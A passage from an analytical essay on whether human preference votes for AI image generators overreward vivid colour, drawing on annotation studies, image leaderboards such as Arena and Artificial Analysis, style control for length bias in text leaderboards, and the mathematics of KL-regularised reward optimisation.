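People still favoured attractive faces when asked to judge fidelity instead of preference. They may also favour vivid images regardless of the question, or they may be able to set colour aside when they have a different question, more time or professional training. If people choose the vivid image only in quick preference votes, that supports Premise 2, because their choice differs from the one they would make on reflection. If they choose it under every condition, the case for bias is weaker, but bias remains possible because a striking image can influence the answer to any question.

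Researchers have varied the question and the judges but have not measured the colour or contrast of the images. Their results therefore show how well a preference vote can substitute for other judgments, but not how much of any difference comes from vividness.

### One question at a time

*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) compared four image generators on 282 prompts, using short votes that the annotation company Rapidata collected through mobile apps. In each session, voters answered only one of three questions: which image they preferred, which was more plausible and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things ("coherence"), or which better matched the prompt. In total, 144,292 people cast more than two million votes.

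Voters judged up to three pairs in each preference or coherence session. These sessions lasted 12.5 seconds on average, so voters had about four seconds per pair in a full session. The app imposed a five-second delay on anyone who answered faster than a set minimum.

| Generator | Preference | Coherence | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
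| Midjourney 5.2 | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

These are Bradley–Terry scores, rescaled so that each column adds up to 100. A generator's predicted share of the votes against a rival is its score divided by the sum of both scores.

FLUX.1 won on all three questions, so nothing here suggests that it gained preference votes at the expense of accuracy. The other three generators finished in opposite orders on preference and coherence, but the reversal is small. DALL-E 3 would get 52.4% of preference votes and 48.8% of coherence votes against Stable Diffusion 3, according to the formula. An error also gave Stable Diffusion 3 bland or senseless images for 19 prompts, which probably reduced its votes on every question. This may partly explain why it finished last on preference, though it still finished second on coherence.

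Across the four generators, preference scores correlate at 0.90 with coherence scores and at 0.78 with prompt-matching scores. The 0.90 mostly reflects FLUX.1's large lead. Ranking the generators by preference gives the right winner on coherence but puts the other three in the wrong order.

The app did not show the prompt when it asked for a preference, so someone choosing between the two harbour images would not know that the user had asked for fog. A vote for the orange one would lead to a mistake about fidelity only if a developer later treated it as evidence that the generator had followed the prompt.

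*BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias and human preference in image generators, also reports a change of rank. Participants judged image quality and match to the prompt separately in each of 459 comparisons. FLUX.1-dev came first on quality but third on match to the prompt. The study included at least five generators, so each pair was compared at most about 46 times on average. An even split of 46 votes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference in rank could be due to chance.

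### Several answers from one person

In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, which introduced the reward model MPS, Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected ratings for 918,315 pairs of images. Three annotators rated both images in each pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality, all on one screen. "Detail" here means well-formed textures, faces and hands, not the amount of fine detail. In one example, the prompt asked for the Grand Canal in Venice with two boats, vivid colours and high contrast. One image was more attractive, but the other matched the prompt better.

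Zhang and colleagues told annotators to base the overall rating on the other three ratings as well as their own taste, so the instructions themselves produce some correlation. The researchers don't report correlations among the four ratings, but they report how often various automatic scorers agreed with each one.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Match to the prompt | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
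| CLIP, trained to match captions | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS, trained on these answers | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

CLIP and the aesthetics predictor were about equally good at predicting the overall rating. If attractiveness had dominated the annotators' overall verdicts, the aesthetics predictor should have done much better than CLIP. PickScore predicted the detail ratings poorly, but MPS predicted them correctly 85.2% of the time, so they were not random, and the annotators were not just giving the same answer to all four questions.

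Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, found closer links between answers to different questions. They had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on overall quality and six attributes: aesthetics, visual artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. Overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, which Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest may matter relatively little to people's preferences.

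That would fit premise 2, since voters who don't care whether the boats are there can easily choose a harbour without them. But the images came from 14 of the best open generators, so both images in most pairs may have contained the requested objects. In that case, their presence could not have decided many votes, however much people cared about it. Composition, which covered whether objects were in the right places, did correlate strongly with the overall rating, so the raters were not ignoring the prompt.

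### What a high correlation can mean

Two answers may correlate strongly because the qualities being judged are really linked. An image with a six-fingered hand is less accurate and, to most people, less attractive. A higher guidance scale can both improve the boats and strengthen the colours. In both cases, someone who judged each quality separately and correctly would still give correlated answers.

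The same pattern would appear if one impression influenced another. A person who loves the orange sky may also rate the boats as better drawn, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students judged a warm instructor to be better looking. In the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, one person gave all seven ratings for a pair, so the correlations could have either cause.

Rapidata asked only one kind of question per session, which makes voters less likely to adjust their answer to one question to fit their answer to another. Other features of the image can still influence a single answer, because someone who is asked only about coherence still sees the orange sky.

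The colour-boosting test proposed for ordinary pairs of images could separate the two explanations if voters had to choose the image with the better-formed hands. Boosting the colour does not change the shape of the hands, so any extra votes for the boosted image would be spill-over from the colour.

A later Rapidata collection could provide a first test without new annotations. Rapidata's *Beyond Image Preferences* points out that a preference vote may not reveal whether someone chose an image for its style, realism or match to the prompt. The company therefore collected 1.5 million annotations, including separate ratings of each image for style, coherence and match to the prompt. A researcher could measure the saturation of these images and check whether it predicts their coherence ratings, not only their style ratings. The images would also differ in other ways, so this would be weaker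 evidence than an experiment.

### Professional designers

Strong colour might impress trained judges less. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers compare posters, logos, flyers and other graphic design from four recent AI generators. All ten judged overall preference. Five also judged mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography, while the other five judged colour accuracy, layout accuracy and whether the requested text was correct. Each question had its own set of 80 prompts. Designers read the prompt first, and the researchers advised them to spend about two minutes on an evaluation, or roughly 20 seconds on each of the six comparisons that a prompt required.

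The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which for two rankings is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

so two designers with a τ of 0.2 agree on 60% of pairs. The average was lowest for colour harmony, at 0.103, or agreement on about 55% of pairs. It was highest for correct text, at 0.224, or 61%. Annotators in the HPD v2 test set, ranking images from its four best generators, had a τ of 0.302, or 65%.

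Designers therefore don't share a single standard of colour that could be used to correct the crowd's choices. Their low agreement doesn't show that they are worse judges, though, because the HPD v2 annotators ranked different images from older generators, and people agree less when images are closer in quality. Graphic design also involves typography and layout, which hardly matter for a picture of a harbour.

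Zhu and colleagues then tested how well reward models trained on ordinary preference votes predicted the designers' majority choice. Averaged over the nine questions, HPSv2.1 was right 54.3% of the time and PickScore 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model trained on the designers' own answers was right 61.1% of the time.

The researchers compare these figures with 74.1% for a single designer. That comparison is too harsh on the models because it counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 69% on the same measure. The reported vote splits imply that a designer would agree with the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The reward models still fall short of that, but by less than 20 points.

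The results for colour are the most relevant to salience bias. On colour harmony, PickScore agreed with the designers in 56.6% of pairs and HPSv2.1 in 57.1%, both above their averages. If training on crowd preferences had led these models to reward colours that designers find garish, agreement should have been below 50%. On colour accuracy, meaning whether the design has the colours the prompt asked for, agreement fell to 47.7% for PickScore and 54.2% for HPSv2.1. PickScore may be better at recognising pleasing colours than requested ones, although the two questions had different prompts and designers.

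Zhu and colleagues did not show the same designs to a crowd, so the comparison between designers and ordinary voters is indirect. More direct comparisons exist, but their experts are not trained in visual work. Parthasarathy and colleagues had college students judge some of the same pairs as the AI researchers, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88. The "experts" in Kirstain and colleagues' study were friends and coworkers. To find out whether training reduces the effect of vividness, researchers would need designers and ordinary voters to judge the same image pairs under the same instructions.

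### More time, and life with the image

The designers took about five times as long per comparison as Rapidata's voters, but they also had different training, answered different questions and judged different images, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A researcher could measure it by showing the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups, one with a three-second limit and the other with a minimum of 30 seconds. If the more colourful image won 58% of the quick votes and 51% of the slow ones, most of its advantage would come from voters deciding quickly.

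Even when people vote slowly, their votes are a poor substitute for judgments made after living with an image. No study appears to have tested whether people still prefer the same generated image after seeing it repeatedly, or measured how satisfied they are after using it. Considered preference is therefore the standard with the least direct evidence.

A researcher could test premise 2 by asking people to choose a phone background from two generated images, installing one of the two at random regardless of their choice, and asking a month later how much they liked it. Random assignment matters because people who get their own choice may defend it or not bother to change it. If people preferred the vivid images at first, but those given the muted ones were happier after a month, that would strongly support the premise.

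### Krea's case against pooled taste

Krea, which makes image-generation tools, developed a generator called FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX.1. Krea openly released it on 31 July 2025 (Krea, 2025). Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes it as an "opinionated" model, which the companies trained to avoid oversaturated textures.

Krea attributes bland images partly to pooling the votes of people with different tastes. According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, a secondhand summary, Krea avoided broad collections of "global" preferences because they often produce average results that please nobody. It instead used internal annotators who understood the style it wanted.

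For example, suppose half of all users like a mean saturation of 0.2 best, the other half like 0.5, and everyone's liking falls with the square of the distance from their favourite. The pooled score is then highest at 0.35, a moderate saturation that is nobody's favourite. Pooling can therefore explain why generated images look alike, but explaining why they look oversaturated also requires that most people like strong colour or overvalue it when they vote.

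Krea used in-house judges again for a later generator. Lee, Millon and colleagues write in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that the last stage of preference optimisation used only human annotations, collected "entirely in house". The annotators knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. The researchers also argue that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks, and that automatic quality filters can discard deliberate artistic choices such as motion blur.

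The report includes evidence that votes are not to blame for all oversaturation. Lee and colleagues say that high saturation was common in earlier versions of the model, and that training on a small, hand-picked set of images helped correct it. Both the problem and the remedy came before the preference training, so Krea's own preference votes cannot have caused the problem.

All of this is a company's account of its own products. Krea has not shown that in-house annotators produce better results than a crowd, for example by training two copies of a generator that differ only in whose votes they used. Black Forest Labs says that FLUX.1 Krea did as well as its closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests, though it gives no figures, and Lee and colleagues place Krea 2 among the top ten on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. If accurate, these claims count against the strongest form of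 the salience argument, because a generator can apparently avoid the oversaturated look and still win plenty of votes. It might have won more with stronger colour, but nobody has published that comparison.

A small group's taste can also be a bias. LoraAI's *FLUX 1 Krea*, a close paraphrase of Krea's explanation, describes the company as biasing the model towards images that "we consider ideal". Krea's staff may be tired of saturated pictures because they look at generated images all day, while a customer who makes one birthday card a year may love them. Judged by that customer's considered preference, the staff would be wrong. A small panel's results also depend heavily on who is in it. In one of the TASTE groups, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five questions.

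Krea could reply that it offers one style among many, and that people who dislike that style can use another generator. This is a good defence of a product openly built around a particular taste, but it would be a weaker defence of a default generator that people use without knowing whose taste it reflects.

Whether pooling does much harm depends on how tastes differ. Zhu and colleagues checked whether their designers split into camps with opposing tastes by counting circles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Circles were no more common than expected by chance for any question, and the researchers conclude that the designers shared a weak common order rather than splitting into camps. That conclusion is too strong, because if three designers always ranked the images one way and two always ranked them in reverse, the majority would always match the three and there would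 be no circles.

### Learning each person's preferences

Developers could avoid choosing between the crowd's taste and a small team's by predicting what each user wants. In *Personalize at Test Time*, the researchers did this with votes from Pick-a-Pic. They first had an AI model label 50,000 images for 512 visual attributes, such as palette, composition and mood, and then compressed these into 50 dimensions. A second network scores any image on the 50 dimensions, and a user's predicted liking for the image is the weighted sum

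r = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

where each s is a score and each λ is that user's weight for it. Every weight has a part that all users share and a part specific to the user. The program keeps the specific part small unless the user's votes support a larger one, which helps when there are only a few votes to learn from.

The researchers tested this on 631 users, holding back 50 comparisons from each. Individual weights predicted about 77% of these choices, compared with about 69.5% for one set of weights shared by everyone. Users with only 11 to 20 comparisons to learn from also benefited. A developer who treats all differences between people as noise therefore loses useful information. The improvement could be somewhat inflated, because the winning image stays on the screen in Pick-a-Pic. Unless the researchers kept each prompt's comparisons together, the same image could appear in both the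 training and test data.

They also used the individual weights to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5. The personalised images won 63.0% of comparisons with ordinary ones, but GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons using a profile of each user's earlier choices, and the users never saw the images.

Personalisation addresses Krea's complaint about pooling, since people who like muted photographs no longer share a score with people who like neon, but it does much less about salience bias. If nearly everyone gives strong colour too much weight in a quick comparison, that error will be in the shared part of the weights, and any extra error from a user who is especially prone to it will be in that user's own part. The 77% measures how well the program predicts further clicks in the same app. To predict considered preferences, it would have to be trained on later choices, such as which images people kept on their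 phones for a month.

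## Length bias in text comparisons and the case for correcting image leaderboards

Developers of language models encountered a similar problem first. People comparing two written answers tend to choose the longer one more often than its content warrants. This length bias affected reward models and leaderboards, and the best-known text leaderboard now corrects for it by default. Image leaderboards could use the same method to correct for colour, contrast and detail, but only some of the reasons for using it on text also apply to images.

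### How researchers measured length bias

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) studied what changes when developers train a language model to score higher on a reward model. Scores rose during training, but the answers also got longer. The researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training and found that most of the gain came from the shift towards longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they still got most of the improvement from ordinary preference training.

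People's own bias towards length can be much smaller than this suggests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tendency for people to choose the longer answer, and neither length nor any other single feature separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which preference training greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the data.

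Length also distorted automatic benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges each new model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model, and developers could raise their model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length (*RainbowPO*, 2024). The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length.

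The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of human votes, from the low 0.90s to 0.98. Chatbot Arena did not yet correct for length, so the closer match suggests only that the AI judge had favored long answers more than human voters did. The corrected ranking could still be biased by length. Developers could also still influence a model's corrected win rate by changing the length of its answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long the researchers told it to make its answers.

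A regression on existing answers can't fully separate length from quality, because longer answers are often more thorough. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for length bias more directly by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. A preference for either length or quality should lead a judge to pick the original over the shortened answer, but only a preference for length should lead it to pick the padded answer over the original. Three of the five AI judges favoured padded answers, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. They also picked the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise quality and still overvalue length. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answers, at −0.12.

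Some reward models now favour concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a language model to rewrite solutions to maths problems at two or three times their length, then measured how often five reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. DeBERTa, an older type of model, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, was right 81.2% of the time with concise solutions and 56.2% with wordy ones. The padding may have made the solutions worse, but a correction that always penalised long answers would have increased this gap.

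### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, began to correct human votes for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which adds four measured differences between the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

log [ P(A wins) / P(B wins) ] = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two models' scores after the correction. The four z terms are the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how much the corresponding difference changes the odds of winning. The ranking program estimates the scores and the coefficients together from all the votes.

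For a feature with value a in one answer and b in the other, z starts as

(a − b) / (a + b)

and the program then puts all four features on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Bordalo and colleagues used a similar ratio to measure which features stand out to a shopper.

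Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer whose relative length is one standard deviation greater should therefore win about 56% of votes, equivalent to a 43-point Elo advantage.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and those for headers and bold text also rose. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so the formatting coefficients included part of the effect of length. The same could easily happen with saturation and contrast, which both rise with the guidance scale.

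The correction moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Correcting length only | Correcting formatting only | Correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

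These changes show that style affected the ranking, but not that the corrected ranking is right. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that length might partly reflect real quality. It gave the example of step-by-step answers to reasoning problems, which are longer and more likely to be correct. The group planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

Style control has since become normal practice for text. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), it has been the default view of Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025. *RSI Arena* uses the same four features in its own ratings and also publishes the uncorrected ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French comparison site Compar:IA, adds measures of vocabulary and fits the regression separately by topic. It also limits extreme differences so that a few unusual pairs of answers can't dominate the estimates.

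The effect of style varies with the task. In *VisionArena* (2024), where people compared written answers about images, correcting for style changed the rankings most for captions. The researchers suggest that when both descriptions are reasonable, users may decide by style. In August 2025, Arena went back to ranking answers based on web searches with the plain Bradley–Terry model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that style had different effects on these answers than in ordinary chat and needed separate study.

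### How well the comparison fits images

Vividness resembles length in the ways that matter most for premise 3. A developer can easily raise either, by telling a model to write more or turning up the saturation. Both are partly tied to real quality, since a longer answer may explain more and a high guidance scale can improve both the boats and the colours. If voters favour either feature even slightly, a leaderboard that doesn't correct for it will include that preference in the generator's score.

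The evidence for images is much weaker. Researchers have padded text answers and measured how people voted on them, and LMSYS has published a length coefficient based on human choices. Nobody has published an equivalent for saturation in generated images. The closest measurements come from photographs with altered colours and from leaderboard simulations with attractive faces.

Length is also a single number, while vividness covers several features, and an image can be high in one and low in another. One example prompt that Arena published with its image categories asks for a misty Danish village with muted highlights and a pewter-grey sky, but also for every thread in a scarf. An image that follows this prompt has weak colour and a lot of detail. A correction based on a single vividness score would treat colour and detail as interchangeable.

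A text answer takes more work to check than an image. A voter can see immediately that one text is longer, but may need several minutes to find out whether it is correct, so it is tempting to judge by length instead of reading. Checking an image for fog and boats takes a few seconds, so voters have less need for a shortcut. But people also decide about images quickly, and the snack experiments suggest that brightness has the most influence on very fast choices. It is hard to predict which of these effects is larger.

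People have a reason to regret choosing a long answer because it takes more time to read, whereas a saturated picture takes no longer to look at than a muted one. Someone who chooses the saturated picture may tire of it, but may also enjoy it for years. The case for calling that choice a mistake, judged by what people would prefer on reflection, is therefore weaker than it is for long answers.

Users sometimes ask for muted pictures, just as they sometimes ask for short answers, but colour is usually part of what an image shows even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as an attempt to find out what people would prefer if every model had the same style. This question is reasonable for two explanations of how to boil an egg. It makes less sense for images if one generator correctly shows fog in grey and the other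 leaves the fog out, because making the images equally colourful would change what they depict.

Finally, extra colour probably starts to look wrong sooner than extra length does. In de Ridder and colleagues' experiments, people rated photographs lower once the colour became too strong. Length also has an optimum, as the varying win rates in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* show, but most people don't reject a text on sight until it is tediously long.

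A correction for colour could allow for this by giving each image a value such as

f(K) = aK − bK²

where K is its saturation, and then using f(K) for one image minus f(K) for the other. With a = 0.8 and b = 1, the value is highest at a saturation of 0.4. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 raises it by 0.03, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by 0.03. With a single coefficient for the difference in saturation, these two changes would cancel out.

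### How a correction can remove real quality

If more colourful images also tend to be truer to the prompt, a correction that measures only colour will take away points for both.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Say one standard deviation of extra colour adds 0.1 to the log-odds of winning, one standard deviation of extra fidelity adds 0.3, and images that are one standard deviation more colourful are on average half a standard deviation more faithful. A regression that leaves out fidelity will estimate the effect of colour as roughly

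0.1 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25

The leaderboard would then subtract about 43 points from a generator whose images are one standard deviation more colourful than its rivals', even though only 17 of those points came from colour and the other 26 came from following the prompt.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites research on two ways of making reward models less dependent on length, one that balanced the training data and one that separated length from quality inside the model. Both made the models less accurate overall at predicting people's preferences. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. A reward model trained to ignore colour might similarly fail on prompts for neon signs and fruit stalls.

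*Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting for one feature shifts training pressure to other features. If a leaderboard corrected only for saturation, developers could still gain votes by increasing contrast or drawing boats with more rigging. This is a reason to measure several features together, though each added feature also makes the regression more likely to remove something that voters were right to value.

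### How the image arenas collect votes

Three image arenas illustrate how much the voters and prompts can differ:

| | Arena | Artificial Analysis | GenAI-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Any visitor | Screened evaluators | Any visitor |
| Prompts | Written by the visitor | Written by the company | Written by the visitor or drawn from a stored set |
| Latest vote counts | 5,367,560 overall (June 2026); 953,510 in the art category (November 2026) | About 575,000 (September 2026) | About 6,300 for text-to-image (October 2024) |
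| Image size | No common size stated | 1024 × 1024 pixels | Differs between generators |

Arena's ratings count only votes cast while the generators are anonymous. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it began limiting repeated prompts in its image data, which keeps a popular prompt from dominating the ranking.

In February 2026, Arena added seven overlapping prompt categories and a filter to remove unsuitable prompts, such as requests for a text-only résumé or a video, or a pasted joke about cryptocurrency. The filter removed about 15% of prompts. This raised the scores of strong generators and lowered those of weak ones, because votes on the removed prompts had been close to random. The largest category, photorealistic and cinematic images, covers about 43% of prompts. The others are commercial design,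 3D images, cartoons and fantasy, art, portraits, and images containing text.

These categories partly answer the criticism in *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) that a generator can rank highly overall while failing at a specific skill such as drawing text. In January 2026, for instance, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked thirteenth overall but sixth for portraits. But none of the categories separates prompts for muted images from prompts for vivid ones. The Danish village is in the photorealistic category, but a photorealistic prompt can also describe a carnival.

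Artificial Analysis began with votes from the general public. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, its site showed visitors a prompt and two images and let them choose the one that better reflected the prompt. The company now uses private evaluators, who choose the image they prefer. It shows them short hints about what to look for, based on the prompt's intended use, the skill being tested and the style. A hint about fog could make an evaluator less likely to overlook it, so salience bias may be weaker in these votes than in Arena's. Comparing votes on the same pairs with and without the hints would test this.

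Artificial Analysis spreads its prompts evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and film, and nine skills, such as lighting and human anatomy. It replaces some prompts every month, partly because the higher-rated generator no longer wins on them more often than chance. This saves votes but could preserve a bias. If strong colour accounts for part of a generator's rating, the generator may lose that advantage on prompts for fog or dim light. Its win rate on those prompts would move closer to 50%, and the company would be more likely to retire them. The company could check whether it retires prompts for muted images more often than other prompts.

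Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists the number of votes for each generator. In late September 2026, the leader had 13,645 votes. The counts for all 165 generators add up to about 1.15 million, or roughly 575,000 separate votes if each vote counts toward both generators in the pair.

GenAI-Arena is a much smaller academic project, described by Jiang, Ku and colleagues in *GenAI Arena*. Visitors could choose either image, call a tie or say that both were bad. As of 24 October 2024, Playground V2.5 led with 1122 points, while SDXL, which has the same architecture, was thirteenth. The researchers credit the difference to training data, but don't report whether Playground's images were more vivid. Most of the generators produced images about 1,000 pixels a side, but two produced them at 512, so some pairs probably also differed in sharpness.

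### Whether any arena corrects for vividness

None of the three describes a correction for colour, contrast or detail. Artificial Analysis comes closest to controlling a visual feature, because it shows evaluators every image at 1024 × 1024 pixels and shrinks images from generators that can only produce larger ones. This prevents a generator from winning simply by supplying more pixels, but it doesn't equalise sharpness or the amount of detail.

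Arena's changelog, up to 26 October 2026, does not list any adjustment of image ratings for these features or for resolution. In September 2025, Arena added a high-resolution version of the generator Seedream 4 as a separate entry instead of adjusting the votes for image size. GenAI-Arena uses the plain Bradley–Terry model and splits each tie evenly between the two generators.

Arena already has most of the software needed to correct its image leaderboards, because LMArena's ranking code produces the style-controlled text rankings. In May 2026, Arena also added corrections for two other biases in votes from a new type of comparison. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena applied these corrections to votes on text, vision, search and documents, but not on generated images.

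### What 35 Elo points would change

Suppose, as an invented example, that one standard deviation of extra saturation adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. A generator whose images are always that much more saturated, but otherwise equal to a rival's, would win about 55% of votes. On the Elo scale, its lead would be

400 × 0.2 / ln 10 ≈ 35 points

The 0.2 is a guess. It is slightly smaller than the 0.249 that LMSYS measured for length, but the length result gives little reason to expect an effect of the same size for colour.

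The importance of 35 points depends on how close the leading generators are:

| Leaderboard | First | Second | Third | Gap between first and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, overall, 3 June 2026 | 1384 | 1280 | 1269 | 115 |
| Artificial Analysis, late September 2026 | 1195 | 1189 | 1171 | 24 |
| Arena, art category, 29 November 2026 | 1422 | 1418 | 1391 | 31 |

On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, an extra 35 points would move the third-placed generator into first. The same gain would move the fourth, at 1153, past the third and to within one point of the second. It would also put the third-placed generator first in Arena's art category. In Arena's overall ranking from June, colour could not have explained the 104-point gap between first and second. It could have affected the lower ranks, where 35 points would have brought the fifth-placed generator level with the second.

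Real generators probably don't differ this consistently. If a generator's images were on average only 0.3 standard deviations more saturated than its rivals', it would gain about 10 points. That is still more than the 6 points between the top two generators at Artificial Analysis, but similar to each one's 9-point margin of error. If all the leading generators were equally vivid, the preference would not affect their order.

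Some improvements are also too large or too specific for colour to be a likely explanation. Microsoft AI's image generator gained 79 points over its predecessor in August 2026, more than twice the amount in the example. Its gain on images containing text was 91 points, and stronger colour does little to correct spelling mistakes.

In the Artificial Analysis ratings, FLUX.1 Krea, which its developers trained to avoid oversaturated textures, had 844 points, and the standard FLUX.1 [dev] had 841. The less saturated style doesn't seem to have lost it votes overall. But the two generators were also trained differently, and improvements elsewhere could have made up for votes lost on colour. Black Forest Labs said FLUX1.1 [pro] was no better than FLUX.1 Krea in its own preference tests, but it was 46 points ahead in these ratings.

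### Separating a generator's look from its quality

A correction has to distinguish a generator's usual look from its quality, which may be harder for images than for text. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 280 prompts from a public leaderboard and made 30 images per prompt with each of 22 generators. A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers. The researchers then assigned each new image to the generator whose average for that prompt was closest. They identified the correct generator 91% of the time, compared with less than 5% by guessing.

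Naseh and colleagues attribute this partly to consistent differences in style, composition, palette and texture, including in details that the prompt leaves open. They didn't measure saturation separately, so the 91% doesn't show how much the palettes differ. If one generator's images were always one standard deviation more colourful than every other generator's, no regression could separate the effect of its colour from that of its quality. A high score and a large colour coefficient would explain the votes equally well. Any estimate of colour's effect has to come from prompts on which the usual difference in colour is larger, smaller or reversed.

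The right amount of colour is also likely to differ for those prompts. An arena could let the coefficient vary between categories, or between prompts that ask for muted, neutral and vivid images. It would also need people to judge how well each image follows its prompt, to avoid penalising a generator for doing what the prompt asked. Until someone has checked the corrected ratings against these judgements, publishing both sets of ratings would be safer than replacing the ordinary ones.

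The randomised colour boost proposed for ordinary pairs of images would avoid much of this difficulty. Artificial Analysis is well placed to run that test because it already resizes some images before evaluators see them. It could boost one image in 5% of comparisons and exclude those votes from the ratings. With 575,000 votes in total, about 28,750 would be available for the test. That would be enough if the votes are independent, since about 26,300 are needed to detect a 51% preference under the formula in Wilson Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*

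## What reward models learn from the comparisons and what optimisation does to it

Arena operators can add a colour term to their formula and measure its size, but a reward model has no such term to inspect, because whatever it has learned about colour is spread across the network's weights.

### Why a reward model credits anything that predicts the choice

If the more colourful image usually wins, giving colourful images higher scores makes a reward model's predictions more accurate, so the model learns to do it. It learns this whatever the reason for the wins, because the comparison data looks the same whether voters liked an orange sky, wanted the well-drawn boats in the same image, or preferred a generator's well-drawn hands when that generator also made the most colourful pictures.

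A reward model can separate the effects of colour and accuracy on people's choices if it can also recognise boats and fog. It would then learn that colour adds little when two images are equally accurate. But a program can compute saturation directly from the pixels, whereas checking for "boats half lost in the mist" requires understanding both the prompt and the image. A model that does this check poorly uses colour as a proxy for accuracy.

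In the invented leaderboard example, a regression that ignored fidelity estimated the effect of colour at 0.25 instead of 0.1. A reward model that couldn't detect fidelity would have the same error. It would still predict votes fairly well, because colourful images do win more often in that example. The error does more harm when a developer trains a generator to raise the score.

### How a small preference becomes a large shift

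Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original generator, so that training doesn't chase the reward without limit. For a given prompt, let p0(x) be the probability that the original generator makes image x, p(x) the probability that the trained one does, and r(x) the reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

average of r(x) under p − β × KL(p, p0)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[p(x)/p0(x)] over the trained generator's images. It is zero when the two generators are identical and grows as they differ more. A larger β penalises this difference more heavily.

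To solve this, define a new distribution

p*(x) = p0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log[p*(x)/p0(x)] + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is best when p equals p*. So the ideal trained generator gives each image its original probability times exp(r(x)/β), up to the constant.

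Now let z be an image's saturation, in standard deviations from the original generator's average for that prompt. Suppose z follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the reward is bz plus other terms that are independent of saturation. After training, the distribution of z is proportional to

exp(−z²/2) × exp(bz/β)

which is proportional to

exp(−(z − b/β)²/2)

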